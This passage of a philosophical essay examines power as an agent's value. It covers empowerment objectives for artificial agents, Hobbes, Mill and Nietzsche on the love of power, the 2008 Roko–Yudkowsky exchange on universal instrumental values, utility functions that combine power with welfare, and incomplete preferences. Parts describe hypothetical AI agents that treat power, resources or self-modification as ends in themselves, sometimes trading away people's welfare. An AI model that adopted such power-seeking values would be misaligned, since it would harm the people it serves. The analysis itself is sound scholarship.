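Galperti and Strulovici proved that if G is increasing and bounded, and its slope stays below a fixed limit smaller than (1 − ρ)/ρ, the formula has exactly one solution in which changes far enough in the future make a negligible difference. The weights ρ, ρ², ρ³, … add up to ρ/(1 − ρ), so the slope limit means that if every later generation's well-being rose by 1, the present generation's would rise by less than 1. As with Ann and Bob, the feedback has to weaken each time round.

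A solution of this kind makes preferences consistent at any one moment but not over time. Suppose ρ is 0.6 and G multiplies well-being by 0.5. Then consumption has a weight of 1 now, 0.3 one period ahead and 0.27 two periods ahead, and each further period multiplies the weight by 0.9. Someone with these preferences would rather have two clinics in two years than one clinic next year, since 2 × 0.27 is more than 0.3. A year later, without having learned anything new, they will abandon that plan because they would rather have one clinic at once than two the year after, since 1 is more than 2 × 0.3.

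Galperti and Strulovici explain the conflict with a grandmother, her son and his daughter. The grandmother counts the girl's well-being directly, and counts it again because it affects the son's. She therefore wants her son to pass on more to his daughter than he would choose to. They proved that if all generations have the same preferences of this kind, the family is consistent over time only if each generation cares about the total well-being of the next generation and not separately about later ones. In *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency* (2013), an earlier version about a single person, they argued that anyone who looks ahead in a logically consistent way must count their overall future well-being, and so will be inconsistent over time. Ivanov (2021) replied that two axioms behind the 2017 result are less appealing than they seem, which weakens its challenge to consistency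 over time.

The governor in the simplest case does not have this problem. Writing out W′ in full shows that she counts later welfare both for itself and through her later power, and together these make next year's value capture everything after this year. If she cared about later welfare only as a part of her later power, her values would have the same form as the family's, and she would lose this consistency. Her own-goal power would also become ambiguous, because it could mean either what she would achieve by keeping to her plan or the smaller amount she will achieve given that she will abandon it.

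### When power depends on the agent's own behaviour

Option power can create a loop too, if its measure depends on how the agent actually behaves. An early proof that such a loop can have a definite solution comes from Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*. They wanted to train artificial agents to collect rewards while keeping their empowerment high. Their agent maximises the expected value of

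Σ γᵗ × (α × R(sₜ, aₜ) + β × log [p(aₜ | sₜ₊₁, sₜ) / π(aₜ | sₜ)])

R is the reward for taking action a in state s, and α and β are the weights on reward and power. The agent's policy π gives the probability that it takes each action in each state. The probability p is what an observer would assign to the action given the states before and after it. The logarithm is therefore large when the action was hard to predict but can be inferred from the resulting state.

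The loop arises because p depends on π. The observer's inferences depend on what the agent usually does, and what the agent should do depends on what the observer can infer. Ordinary empowerment avoids the loop because it does not depend on how the agent actually chooses.

This makes a large difference to the governor whose eight policies lead to eight different results. Her empowerment is 3 bits even if she always opens the clinic. Under the new formula she gets 3 bits only if she chooses evenly at random, and 0 if she always opens the clinic, because her choice is then completely predictable. She has to vary her behaviour to get any credit for power. Suppose she is choosing between a clinic worth 1 and a road worth 0, and the future is the same either way. With both weights at 1 and natural logarithms, her best policy is to build the road 27 per cent of the time, even though she thinks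 the clinic is better.

Leibfried and colleagues proved that if rewards are bounded, each state has exactly one optimal value. Their proof has three steps:

- They hold π and p fixed. Each round of substitution multiplies the influence of the starting guess by γ, so the guess stops mattering and only one set of values remains.
- They find the best π and p for a single round by alternating between them, working out the best p for the current π and then the best π for that p. A method from information theory, the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, shows that this converges to the best pair.
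- They show that the values under the best pair solve the full equation. Given any two solutions, each must be at least as high as the other in every state, so they are equal.

The theorem shows that the values are unique and that at least one best policy exists, though there may be more than one. A second theorem shows that repeated substitution converges to the right values, with the largest possible error shrinking by a factor of γ each round.

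β can be as large as one likes, unlike the weight λ on own-goal power. The average power bonus in one step is at most β times the logarithm of the number of actions, however good the agent's prospects are. Own-goal power has no such ceiling because it grows with the value of everything the agent can achieve, including power itself.

The researchers tested the method on a 16-by-16 grid where an agent could move in eight directions or stay put. It earned a reward of 2 for reaching a goal in the lower left. With all the weight on reward, squares near the goal had the highest values. With all the weight on power, the open area at the upper right had the highest values, and corners and dead ends had low values. In another grid, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the goal had a low value for an agent that cared only about power.

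In simulated robot tasks, adding empowerment often helped early in training, but it did not consistently beat the strongest standard method. Leibfried and colleagues attributed this partly to cases where seeking reward conflicts with seeking power.

They also tried a version without the loop. The agent first learns how much empowerment each state offers, ignoring rewards, and then treats those figures as a fixed bonus. A governor built this way could open the clinic every time and still receive the full bonus for having alternatives, which is closer to valuing what she could do.

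### Own-goal power with no other goals

If the governor has no other values, r is always 0, and her equation becomes

W = γW′/(1 − λ)

With γ at 0.9 and λ at 0.05, each year's value is 0.947 times the next year's. Unless the value grows without limit, W must be 0 everywhere. The equation also allows a position whose value rises by about 5.6 per cent a year forever, but each year's value would depend entirely on the next year's, and she would never get anything out of it.

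If every position is worth 0, she has no reason to prefer one to another. She would be as content in prison as in office, because neither helps or hinders her in getting anything she wants. The agent on the grid, which valued option power, still preferred open spaces to dead ends even when it gave weight only to power.

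## Could power be an agent's only value?

The governor who wants only own-goal power is as content in prison as in office, which suggests that power may be worth nothing to an agent that has no other values. This worry is the opposite of the common fear that a love of power will crowd out an agent's other values.

### A desire that ends only in death

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes built this dependence into his definition of power. In chapter 10 of *Leviathan* (1651), he calls a person's power "his present means, to obtain some future apparent good". It includes natural abilities such as strength and eloquence, and the riches, reputation and friends that people gain by using them. On this definition, nobody could want only power. The future good might be more power, but that too would have to be a means to something, and if nothing in the series were wanted for its own sake, none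 of it would be worth having.

A chapter later, Hobbes attributes to all mankind "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power, that ceaseth only in death". His explanation suggests that people want this power for security rather than for its own sake. He thinks many would be content with moderate power if they could be sure of keeping it, but they seek more because they cannot otherwise protect what they have.

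Suppose the governor needs 10 supporters in the legislature to keep her clinics open, but a rival with at least as many supporters as she has could close them. If the rival has 12, she needs 13. The rival also has projects to protect, so he or she then needs 14. Each needs more than 10 only to stay ahead of the other, but neither can safely stop recruiting supporters.

Hobbes treats the desire for power as mostly instrumental. He says that once kings have secured their power, some come to desire fame and others ease and sensual pleasure. But he allows for exceptions in chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, where he describes people who enjoy contemplating their own power in acts of conquest and who conquer more than their safety requires. Even they may want power for the enjoyment it brings them. Hobbes needs only a few such people for his argument, because their existence forces everyone else to keep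 expanding in self-defence.

### How a means becomes an end

John Stuart Mill thought that a desire for power could start out as Hobbes describes and then change. In chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism* (1861), he defends the view that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, so he has to explain why people seem to want virtue for itself. He answers by comparing virtue with money. People originally want money only for what it buys, he says, but the desire to possess it is often stronger than the desire to use it, and can keep growing while the desires it once served fade.

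Mill explains this by association. Money helps people get so many of the things they want that they come to want money for itself. He says the same of power and fame, except that these also seem to bring some immediate pleasure naturally. People are still drawn to power and fame mainly because they help in getting other things, but in some people the resulting desire becomes stronger than every other. Power has then changed from a means to happiness into one part of their happiness, along with such things as music and health.

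On this account, the governor may have entered politics only to open clinics. Over twenty years, holding office got her most of what she wanted, and she now also wants office for its own sake. Her utility function has a new term for power alongside the original term for welfare.

G. E. Moore objected in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that Mill had blurred the difference between means and ends. Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and a coin cannot be part of a pleasant feeling. This is a serious problem for Mill's claim that happiness is the only end, but much less of a problem for his psychological claim that people come to want power for itself, which can be true even if power is not part of their happiness.

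On Mill's account, an agent needs other values to acquire a love of power, but not to keep it. The governor came to love office only because it first served her other aims. Once she loves it, nothing in the mechanism prevents those aims from disappearing, as they may for a miser who no longer wants anything money can buy.

### Something to overcome

Friedrich Nietzsche is the philosopher most often associated with the idea that power is the only ultimate aim. In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886) he writes that a living thing wants above all to discharge its strength, and that self-preservation is only one of the results. On a traditional reading, he thinks that every desire is ultimately a desire for power, and that people eat, study and govern to get it.

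Maudemarie Clark objects to this reading in *Nietzsche on Truth and Philosophy* (1990). If power is the ability to get what one wants, a creature that wanted only power would have no other wants to satisfy with it. The governor with no values except own-goal power has the same problem. Clark therefore takes the will to power to be a second-order desire to be effective at satisfying one's other desires.

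Bernard Reginster agrees that the will to power needs other desires, but for a different reason. In *The Affirmation of Life* (2006), he reads the will to power as a desire to overcome resistance in the pursuit of some definite goal. A mountain is an obstacle only to someone who wants to reach the top or the other side. A person with no such goal meets no resistance and so has nothing to overcome.

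The two readings lead to different choices. Suppose the governor can get her clinic by signing a form or by winning over a hostile legislature, and is sure to succeed either way. Reginster's kind of power gives her a reason to choose the legislature, since signing a form overcomes no resistance, but Clark's kind doesn't. Reginster's reading also explains why the desire for power is never satisfied for long. Each success removes the resistance that made the success worth having, so the governor must look for a harder project.

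In a notebook entry of 1887, Nietzsche writes that the will to power can express itself only against resistance, and so seeks out what resists it. This favours Reginster's account, since Clark's reading has trouble explaining why anyone would look for obstacles. But other passages fit Reginster's account less well. Elsewhere in *Beyond Good and Evil*, Nietzsche describes life as essentially the overpowering of what is foreign and weaker, whereas an agent that wanted resistance would do better to challenge the strong.

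Even if Reginster is right about Nietzsche, that does not show that an agent needs a second terminal value. People who play games often take up an aim for the sake of the struggle, which the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls "striving play" in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020). A climber may choose a summit because it is difficult to reach and try desperately to reach it, without valuing being there. The governor could take up land reform for the same reason. She would have to care about succeeding while she worked on it, but she would have been just as happy with any other equally hard project. Overcoming resistance would then be her only terminal value, and she would adopt her other ends to serve it.

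### Options with nothing to use them for

Option power does not have this problem, because it does not depend on what the agent wants. A governor with no other values could still rank any two positions by it, so she would have definite preferences, even if they seem pointless to us.

Experiments with artificial agents support this. Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), an essay on AI and human motivation, collects cases in which agents pursued only some version of empowerment but behaved as though they had been given a task. In simple simulated worlds, some moved to the centres of rooms and mazes, used keys, blocked lava and escaped from predators. Others learned to run and hop.

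However, what such an agent wants depends heavily on the formula. If the formula measures the agent's influence on its own sensors, the agent can score very well by standing in front of a mirror, where every movement changes what it sees. Cannell prefers to measure influence on the state of the world. That measure can still count actions that are possible in principle even though the agent could never work them out. For example, some string of characters that you could type right now would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so a formula that counts every possible string treats this money as already yours. Cannell suggests counting only results that the agent could realistically reach with its limited computing.

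More broadly, Cannell claims that empowerment explains most of what people want. Natural selection favours animals that leave descendants, but a person's brain goes through roughly 100 billion cycles of activity before that person reproduces, which is much too far ahead to plan for in detail. Selection therefore favoured seeking empowerment, a nearer target that helps with almost any distant one. Cannell derives curiosity, the desire for status and even fun from it.

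Cannell qualifies his title with "almost". He concedes that organisms that valued only empowerment would never mate, so he adds sexual attraction, along with the empathy and love that tie people to their families and allies. His essay supports the view that option power can guide behaviour by itself, but he does not think that any animal is guided by it alone.

Cannell proposes building AI systems that value human empowerment instead of their own. He cites an early test by Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, in which an artificial assistant tried to preserve another agent's choices without knowing that agent's goal. The assistant opened a door for the other agent. If it planned far enough ahead, it also stood aside to let the other agent go down a narrow tunnel to a reward. When it planned less far ahead, it blocked the tunnel, because the other agent would have had few places to go while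 inside.

He supports the proposal by arguing that, whatever your values are, maximising your power now is the same as serving those values in the long term. But on this argument, power is a stand-in for other values. If people wanted only power, the argument would give the AI no reason to empower them.

Readers of the essay criticized the same weakness. Charlie Steiner objected that an AI of this kind would want people to accumulate resources and never spend them. Another reader pointed out that people want fun as an end in itself, even if the desire for it evolved because fun tended to make their ancestors more powerful. Cannell expects the values that differ most from empowerment to drift anyway, but the same reader argued that those values decide what the future will contain. Cannell replied that the AI could use what it had learned about human values for the short term and empowerment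 for the long term. This is sensible, but it means that power is no longer the only value.

### The 2008 exchange

Cannell wants power to stand in for other values. In 2008, a blogger writing as Roko made the more radical proposal that it should replace them. He called the means that serve almost any goal "universal instrumental values" and proposed that we adopt them as our terminal values. He thought the resulting morality would be more objective than one based on what humans happen to like.

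A commenter on Roko's blog pointed out that agents who want the same means need not agree about anything. One agent might want to maximize pleasure and another to maximize suffering. Each wants power for agents like itself, and each would prefer both to have less power if that helped its own side. Roko replied that he had been ambiguous, and that he meant each agent, considered in isolation, would arrive at the same idea of what to do.

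Richard Hollerith, who took part in the same discussions, already held a view of this kind, which he called "goal system zero". He illustrates it with two agents, one that wants the universe to contain as many new experiences as possible and one that wants as many gold atoms as possible. Both would begin in much the same way, by securing energy, learning to rewrite their own source code, finding out what other agents were nearby and whether those agents' goals conflicted with theirs, negotiating where fighting would leave everyone worse off, and improving their knowledge of physics. Hollerith's goal is for everyone to do these things as ends in themselves.

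He accepted the consequences, saying that he valued friendship, love, pleasure and his own survival only as means. He also thought that a billion galaxies devoted to fun would be wasted as completely as a billion galaxies devoted to pain, unless the fun was useful for something else.

Yudkowsky replied to Roko in *Invisible Frameworks* (22 August 2008), arguing first that no means is strictly universal. For any button that agents might find useful to press, there could be a mind whose utility function depends only on not pressing it. If we decide how much weight to give each possible mind, we can find buttons that a large majority would press, such as one that supplies free energy. But an agent that only pressed such buttons would have lost sight of what they were for. Driving is useful for buying chocolate, getting to parties and even making more cars, so on Roko's principle we should drive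 around with no destination. Yudkowsky suspected that Roko had overlooked such cases because he considered only means that humans find attractive, such as creativity.

A commenter named Marcello gave the harsher example of destroying every agent with different goals. This seems useful for almost any goal, so by the same principle it too should become a terminal value. Another commenter replied that it rarely is useful, because wars cost so much. With this reply, the principle avoids that one result, but only while wars remain expensive.

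Yudkowsky also accused Roko of counting the same value twice. Suppose a bar of chocolate is worth 1 to you and driving to the shop gives you a 0.9 chance of getting one. The drive has an expected utility of 0.9, so if a neighbour offers you a bar, you stay at home. Now suppose you make driving a terminal value worth 0.9, because that is how useful it has been. The drive's expected utility becomes 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, so you turn down the neighbour's bar and drive to the shop for a 0.9 chance of one. If you hear that an earthquake has destroyed the shop's stock, the drive is still worth 0.9 to you, so you go anyway.

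The rest of the reply concerned objectivity. Once we fix the weights on possible minds and say what counts as the same action, the question "How many agents would do this?" has one correct answer, but so does "How much health is there in this region?" Yudkowsky imagined creatures who care only about sorting pebbles into heaps whose sizes are prime numbers. They reject a heap of 91 because 91 is 7 times 13, which is an objective fact. None of these facts gives us a reason to care about primes, health or the number of agents who would do something. Most possible agents would not care how many others share their means, so the argument for universal values would not appeal to them.

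Roko at first resisted. He accused Yudkowsky of assuming that a morality is objective only if it would persuade every possible mind. No theory could pass that test, because one possible mind answers "I disagree" to everything. Roko said that other standards "rooted in reality itself" might single out some values as special, although it might be better to call these values "objectively canonical" than right. He would not build them into a powerful AI, which he thought should have the values that people already hold. He was trying to make the philosophy of transhumanism, the movement that hopes to improve human beings through technology, more precise.

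In a later comment, after long thought, Roko called the criticism largely correct. He now accepted that finding universal values attractive is itself a preference, which another agent could reject. He thought one could probably still define an "objectively canonical" set of values, but no longer saw why anyone should care about it.

Neither the reply nor the retraction shows that Roko's values are incoherent. Yudkowsky said an AI that followed them would fly starships around with no destination, and he objected that this would not be right. Such an AI could still have consistent preferences.

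### Does being useful for everything make a thing worth wanting?

Hollerith conceded that the usefulness of goal system zero was not a good reason to value it for itself, but he kept the goal. He wrote that he had mentioned common means only because they gave the quickest way to explain it. A commenter named Carl objected that avoiding conversion to goal system zero is itself useful for nearly every goal. Hollerith answered that the same is true of avoiding conversion to almost any other goal system. That reply is fair because Hollerith did not base his values on their usefulness. Roko did, so his principle implies, among other things, that an agent should resist the change of values the principle prescribes.

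Hollerith also argued that we should prefer simple sets of values for the same reason that, all else being equal, we prefer simple theories to complicated ones. But the preference for simple theories helps us choose among theories that fit the evidence, and Hollerith held that nothing counts as evidence for or against a value. Simplicity also doesn't favor power in particular, because wanting only gold atoms is at least as simple, and wanting nothing is simpler.

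Agents with different goals all want money because it buys the different things they want. Their agreement doesn't support the argument from usefulness, since we can explain it without supposing that money is also worth having for its own sake. Agreement is evidence when the fact agreed on explains it. If a thousand witnesses say that a car was red, it probably was, because the car's colour explains what they say.

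Uncertainty gives a better reason to seek power. An agent that does not yet know what is worth wanting can sensibly gather options until it finds out. But this is Kreps's preference for flexibility, in which the agent values options only as a means. The reason disappears once the agent has settled what it wants and its circumstances are secure.

An agent might also achieve its other goals better if it wanted power for its own sake. Planning takes effort, and an agent that simply liked having options might make fewer mistakes than one that had to work out the use of each. This would give the agent a reason to acquire a desire for power, and it may be why people evolved one. But the usefulness of the desire doesn't show that power is worth wanting for its own sake. Similarly, an insomniac may have good reason to stop caring about sleep, because she would then sleep better, but sleep would still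 be as good for her as before. The philosopher Nick Land's argument that competition selects for agents that want power has the same problem, since a desire can help an agent survive even if its object isn't worth wanting.

So usefulness gives an agent no reason to want power for itself. How much this matters depends on whether terminal values need reasons. Followers of Hume think they do not. On their view, an agent that wants only options is making no mistake, just like one that wants only gold atoms, even though neither can justify its value to an agent that does not share it.

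## How can power and other values be combined in one function?

If terminal values need no reasons, the governor can want both power and the residents' welfare for their own sake without making a mistake. She still has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. So far she has done this by adding them, as in U = welfare + 2 × office. She could also combine them in other ways, some of which protect the residents much better than others.

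Suppose she has three offers. Welfare runs from 0 to 100, and her power is the number of officials who carry out her orders. Under A she stays in her present post, where welfare is 80 and she has 20 officials. Under B she takes over the schools and runs them badly, so welfare falls to 50 but she has 50 officials. Under C she joins a national government that abandons the province, so welfare falls to 0 but she has 5,000 officials. Each offer describes a whole outcome, so it doesn't matter here when she gets the power.

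| Way of combining | A (80, 20) | B (50, 50) | C (0, 5,000) | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, k = 0.1 | 82 | 55 | 500 | C |
| Sum with a power term that levels off | 99 | 78 | 30 | A |
| Product | 1,600 | 2,500 | 0 | B |
| Welfare first, power to break ties | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | A |
| Power first, welfare to break ties | 3rd | 2nd | 1st | C |
| Most power with welfare at least 40 | 20 | 50 | below the floor | B |

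### Adding

The simplest function is a weighted sum, U = welfare + k × power. B gives her 30 more officials than A but 30 fewer points of welfare, so she prefers B to A when k is above 1. But she never chooses B if C is available, because C scores higher than A once k is above about 0.016. At k = 0.1, C scores 500 and A scores 82.

A governor with k = 0.1 would give up only a tenth of a point of welfare for one more official, but C offers so many officials that she still abandons the province. Lowering k only increases the number of officials needed to make her do this. At k = 0.001 she turns C down, but she would accept the same ruin for 100,000 officials. For any weight above zero, some amount of power outweighs the entire welfare scale. Even a small chance of power can be enough. At k = 0.1, one chance in a thousand of commanding a million officials is worth 0.001 × 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100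 points, so she would ruin the province for that too.

This happens because she is adding a quantity with no upper limit to one that stops at 100. Welfare would swamp power in the same way if power stopped at 100 and welfare had no limit. The power bonus that Leibfried and colleagues gave their artificial agents avoids the problem because it has an upper limit at each step.

A ceiling on the governor's power term would also stop it from swamping welfare. One such term is 30(1 − e^(−power/20)), which starts at 0, rises quickly and never reaches 30. It is worth 19 points at 20 officials, 27.5 at 50 and almost exactly 30 at 5,000, so A now wins with about 99 points against 30 for C. This governor still loves power, and her first official is worth about 1.5 points of welfare to her, roughly fifteen times as much as to the governor with k = 0.1. But she would never give up more than 30 points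 of welfare for power, or more than 11 once she has 20 officials.

One reason to use this curve is that an agent has a curve of this shape if it dislikes risk and its attitude to a given gamble doesn't depend on how much it already has. This follows from a result of John Pratt's that Keeney (1971) uses in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*. For this governor, an even chance of gaining 20 officials is as good as gaining 7.6 for certain, whether she starts with none or with a thousand.

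Other curves flatten but have no ceiling. If her power term is 2 × log₂(power), A scores 89 and C scores 25, and she would ruin the province only if doing so gave her control of about 22 trillion officials. She is unlikely to reach that number if she counts officials, but if she counts options instead, 45 independent yes-or-no decisions would be enough, because they would give her 35 trillion combinations to choose from.

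The drawback of a ceiling is that she almost stops wanting power once she has plenty. Beyond 100 officials, no amount of additional power is worth more than 0.2 points to her. Someone who thinks a real love of power is insatiable will say she has a different, tamer desire.

### Multiplying

If she multiplies welfare by power, B wins with 2,500, and C scores 0 because it leaves the residents with no welfare. But multiplying protects the residents only against ending up with exactly zero. If C left them with a single point of welfare, it would score 5,000 and beat B.

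Multiplying also makes her concern for the residents depend on her having power. When her power is 0, the product is 0 whether they prosper or starve, so she would not care what happens to them after she lost all her power. It is doubtful whether such a governor values their welfare for its own sake.

Decision analysts have worked out when an agent's preferences justify combining values as a sum or a product. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa gave the standard account in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). The field, *multi-attribute utility theory*, has mostly dealt with practical problems. For example, *Preference Models of Environmental Impact* (Keeney, 1976) describes a study of nuclear power stations on the New England coast that weighed their cost and capacity against the number of people living nearby and the temperature of the water released.

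The theory relies on two conditions:

- *Preferential independence*: the agent's trade-offs between two values do not depend on the level of any others. The number of officials the governor would accept for a point of welfare would be the same whether or not she was happily married.
- *Utility independence*: the agent's preferences among gambles on one value do not depend on the level at which the others stay fixed. The governor would take the same gambles on power whether the residents were rich or poor.

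With only two values, preferential independence has no work to do. If each value is utility independent of the other, her function must have the form

U = w + p + c × w × p

where w is what welfare is worth to her when she has no power, p is what power is worth to her when welfare is 0, and c is a constant for how they interact. If c is 0, this is a sum. Otherwise it is a product in disguise, because 1 + cU = (1 + cw)(1 + cp).

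Keeney derived the formula as follows. If her attitude to gambles on power is the same at every level of welfare, the curve for power at one level of welfare must be a stretched and shifted copy of the curve at any other level. The same holds for welfare at different levels of power. Both conditions can hold for one function only if the stretching increases linearly with the value of the other good, and c is the slope of that increase.

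A governor's choice between two coin tosses shows the sign of c. The first toss gives her the most welfare and the most power on heads, and neither on tails. The second gives her the most welfare but no power on heads, and the most power but no welfare on tails. If welfare is worth at most 100 points and power at most 30, a governor who simply adds the two values scores each toss at 65 on average and has no preference. If she prefers the first toss, c is positive and each value makes the other worth more. If she prefers the second, c is negative and having one value partly makes up for lacking the other.

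With three or more values, the agent's preferences must meet more conditions. Keeney's method in *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974) needs only as many assumptions as there are values. Each assumption concerns either a trade-off between two values or a gamble on one, so a person can check it by introspection. Keeney applied the method to a six-value problem about Mexico City's airport.

### Does power meet the conditions?

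The conditions concern only the governor's preferences. Governors with many officials may run richer provinces in practice, but even if power and welfare nearly always rise together, she can prefer the same gambles at every level of welfare.

A more serious worry is that the worth of power depends on what else she has. Suppose she would take a gamble to gain 50 more officials during a famine but not in a good year. This violates utility independence. Keeney (1981), in *Analysis of Preference Dependencies among Objectives*, recommends first finding out why values interact, then splitting or redefining them so that they interact less. Here they probably interact because officials can distribute food. That value is instrumental, and including it in the power term would count the same benefit twice, as Roko's proposal did. Once she removes it, she may well value power for its own sake equally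 in every year.

Some interactions would remain after this treatment. She might find it more satisfying to govern a flourishing province than a wretched one, even if she could do no more for it, and a positive c represents this. But the formula can't represent a preference for power that reverses depending on how the province is doing. If she would be ashamed to hold any power over a starving province, more power is worse for her in a famine and better in a good year, so describing her values requires a more complicated function.

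Own-goal power is the hardest kind to separate from the residents' welfare. To test whether the two are independent, she has to imagine that welfare stays the same while her ability to improve it varies, which is possible only if she never uses that ability. Option power and power over other people are easier to separate from welfare, so a sum or a product is easier to justify for them.

### Strict priority and floors

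A governor who wants to protect the residents completely might put welfare first and use power only to break ties. She then ranks A above B and B above C, however many officials C offers. But her preferences break the continuity axiom. Suppose A is improved to offer 50 officials instead of 20, with welfare still at 80. She prefers the improved offer to A, and A to C, so continuity requires her to prefer the improved offer to A even when it carries some small enough chance of C. She would refuse any such chance, because even one in a billion brings expected welfare below 80, and no amount of power can make up for that. Her preferences therefore can't be represented by a single number for each offer. They need a pair of numbers, one for welfare and one for power, with power compared only when welfare is equal.

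Exact ties are also very rare. She would rather have welfare of 80.000001 with no power than welfare of 80 with 5,000 officials. When the results are uncertain, two options almost never have exactly the same expected welfare, so her love of power would hardly ever affect what she does. If she put power first instead, she would hardly ever act on her concern for the residents.

She could give the lower value more influence by treating small differences in welfare as ties, but this leads to circular preferences. Suppose she ignores welfare differences of less than 5 points and compares (80, 10), (76, 20) and (72, 30), where the first number is welfare and the second is power. She prefers the second option to the first and the third to the second, since each has more power and only 4 points less welfare. But she prefers the first to the third, because an 8-point difference in welfare is too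 large to ignore.

A floor on welfare is less extreme. She might seek as much power as possible provided that welfare stays at 40 or more, which leads her to B. With a floor of 60, she would choose A. But welfare above the floor matters only for breaking ties, so with a floor of 40 she would let welfare fall from 50 to 40 in return for one more official.

She also has to decide how to treat risk. If she refuses any chance of falling below the floor, her preferences violate continuity again. If she instead subtracts a fixed penalty for falling below it, an unlimited power term can outweigh the penalty. With a penalty of 1,000 and a point for each official, C has the highest score, 4,000.

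A floor works much better with a power term that levels off. Suppose power can add at most 30 points, and falling below the floor subtracts 300. She would then never accept more than an extra 10 per cent chance of falling below it for any gain in power, because 10 per cent of 300 is 30. She can also keep an ordinary welfare term, so that she still cares how well the residents do above the floor. Her preferences satisfy all four axioms because she maximises the expected value of this single function of outcomes.

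### What a weight means

A weight of 0.1 on power is meaningless until we know the units. If the governor counts officials in hundreds, C offers 50 units of power instead of 5,000, and she needs a weight of 10 to express the same preferences. For the same reason, she can meaningfully say that a particular change in welfare matters more to her than a particular change in power, but not that welfare matters more to her than power in general.

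Decision analysts often set the worst available result on each value to 0 and the best to 1. The wider the gap between worst and best, the more weight the value should get. For example, a choice between 20 and 5,000 officials matters more than one between 20 and 50. People find this hard to keep in mind. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments on three ways of asking people for their weights. When people rated directly how important each value was, their ratings did not respond to the range.

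Philosophers who study moral uncertainty face a similar problem. Someone who is unsure which of two moral theories is right may want to give both some influence, but each theory has its own scale, and the two may share no unit. Ted Lockhart proposed equalising the ranges, so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same size on every theory. William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord argue in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* for equalising the variance instead, which measures how widely the values of all the options are spread around their average. They think this is the most plausible way to give each theory equal influence.

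The two methods rank the governor's offers differently. Welfare ranges over 80 points and power over 4,980 officials, so equalising the ranges makes one official worth 80/4,980, or about 0.016 points of welfare, and A and C tie. The standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) are about 33 points for welfare and 2,341 officials for power. Equalising them makes one official worth 33/2,341, or about 0.014 points, and A scores highest.

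Both results depend on which offers she has. If C is withdrawn, welfare and power each have a range of 30, so an official becomes worth a full point of welfare and A ties with B. Both methods give a tie whenever there are only two options and each is better on one value. She would therefore be indifferent between her present post and one with one more official but 80 fewer points of welfare, and also between her present post and one with 5,000 more officials but one point less welfare.

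*Interval-Scale Theories and Variance Voting* also defends the use of variance, and it discusses whether to set the scales separately for each decision or once for all possible decisions. Setting them once gives her a stable exchange rate between power and her other values, but she must then say how much power is possible. If there is no upper limit, the range of power is infinite, and equalizing the ranges would make each official worth nothing, so power would get no weight from a method meant to give it equal weight.

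A person divided between moral theories wants a compromise that is fair to both, but the governor doesn't owe her own desires fairness. If she already knows how many officials would make up for the loss of a point of welfare, her preferences have fixed the scale. She needs another method only if she doesn't know.

### Values that an agent cannot compare

Suppose a governor can stay in office or move abroad with the man she loves. She doesn't prefer either option, and she doesn't regard them as equally good. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) describes a test that distinguishes this attitude from indifference. If she were indifferent, any small improvement to one option would make her prefer it, just as she would prefer one of two ten-dollar pots if it gained a dollar. If staying in office with one more official on her staff would be better, but she would still be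 undecided about moving abroad, she has a *preferential gap*. Her preferences are then incomplete, so no utility function can represent them.

Forcing people to choose between two alternatives can hide the fact that they find them incomparable. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes this criticism of the data that developers use to align AI systems with human values. The people who provide the data must always say which alternative they prefer, so a perfectly rational person with incomparable values can appear irrational.

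A set of utility functions, rather than a single one, can describe an agent with incomplete preferences. The agent prefers X to Y only if X scores higher on every function in the set. Suppose the governor's weight on power could be anything from 0.005 to 0.1, and she has no view about where in that range it falls. She prefers A to B because A scores higher at every weight in the range. But C scores 25 at a weight of 0.005 and 500 at a weight of 0.1. It scores higher than A and B at some weights and lower at others, so she has no preference between C and either A or B.

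It may seem that someone could exploit her. She starts with A, and her preferences permit her to swap it for C and then swap C for B. She would end up with B, though she prefers A and could have kept it. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a scheme of this kind, called a *money pump*. Gustafsson discusses it in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), where he defends all four axioms with similar arguments.

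Thornley replies that the agent can protect herself with a simple policy of never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. After giving up A, she keeps C and refuses B. She doesn't prefer B to C, so by her own standards she loses nothing by refusing it. If her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers, the policy never requires her to act against a preference. It would do so only if every option at the second step were worse than one available at the first, and in that case she would not have gone on to the second step.

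According to Thornley, the theorems that writers on AI safety often cite don't prove that an agent must maximise expected utility or else pursue a plan that is worse by its own standards. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't refer to such plans, and the complete class theorem assumes completeness. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms also assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with preferential gaps.

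John Wentworth and David Lorell disagree with this view in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). In their example, two friends who share a pizza swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. Both like pepperoni better than mushroom, but the first friend ranks anchovy above both and the second ranks it below both. The second would veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and the first would veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They can therefore get stuck with mushroom, even when making both swaps would get them the pepperoni they both prefer to it.

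The friends could do better by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes. They can use a random device, with the chances set so that they end up with anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. Both gain, and if they each give up a veto, their joint preferences become complete. The governor is in the same position if she starts with B and can reach A only through C. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to complete them.

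But the friends get stuck only because they judge each swap by itself. A governor who looks ahead would accept C in order to reach A. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives a general rule for choosing this way. The agent compares whole plans and discards any that is worse than another. It then chooses freely among the rest, but avoids any that was worse than another of them at an earlier stage. The paper proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even when it is uncertain what offers will come.

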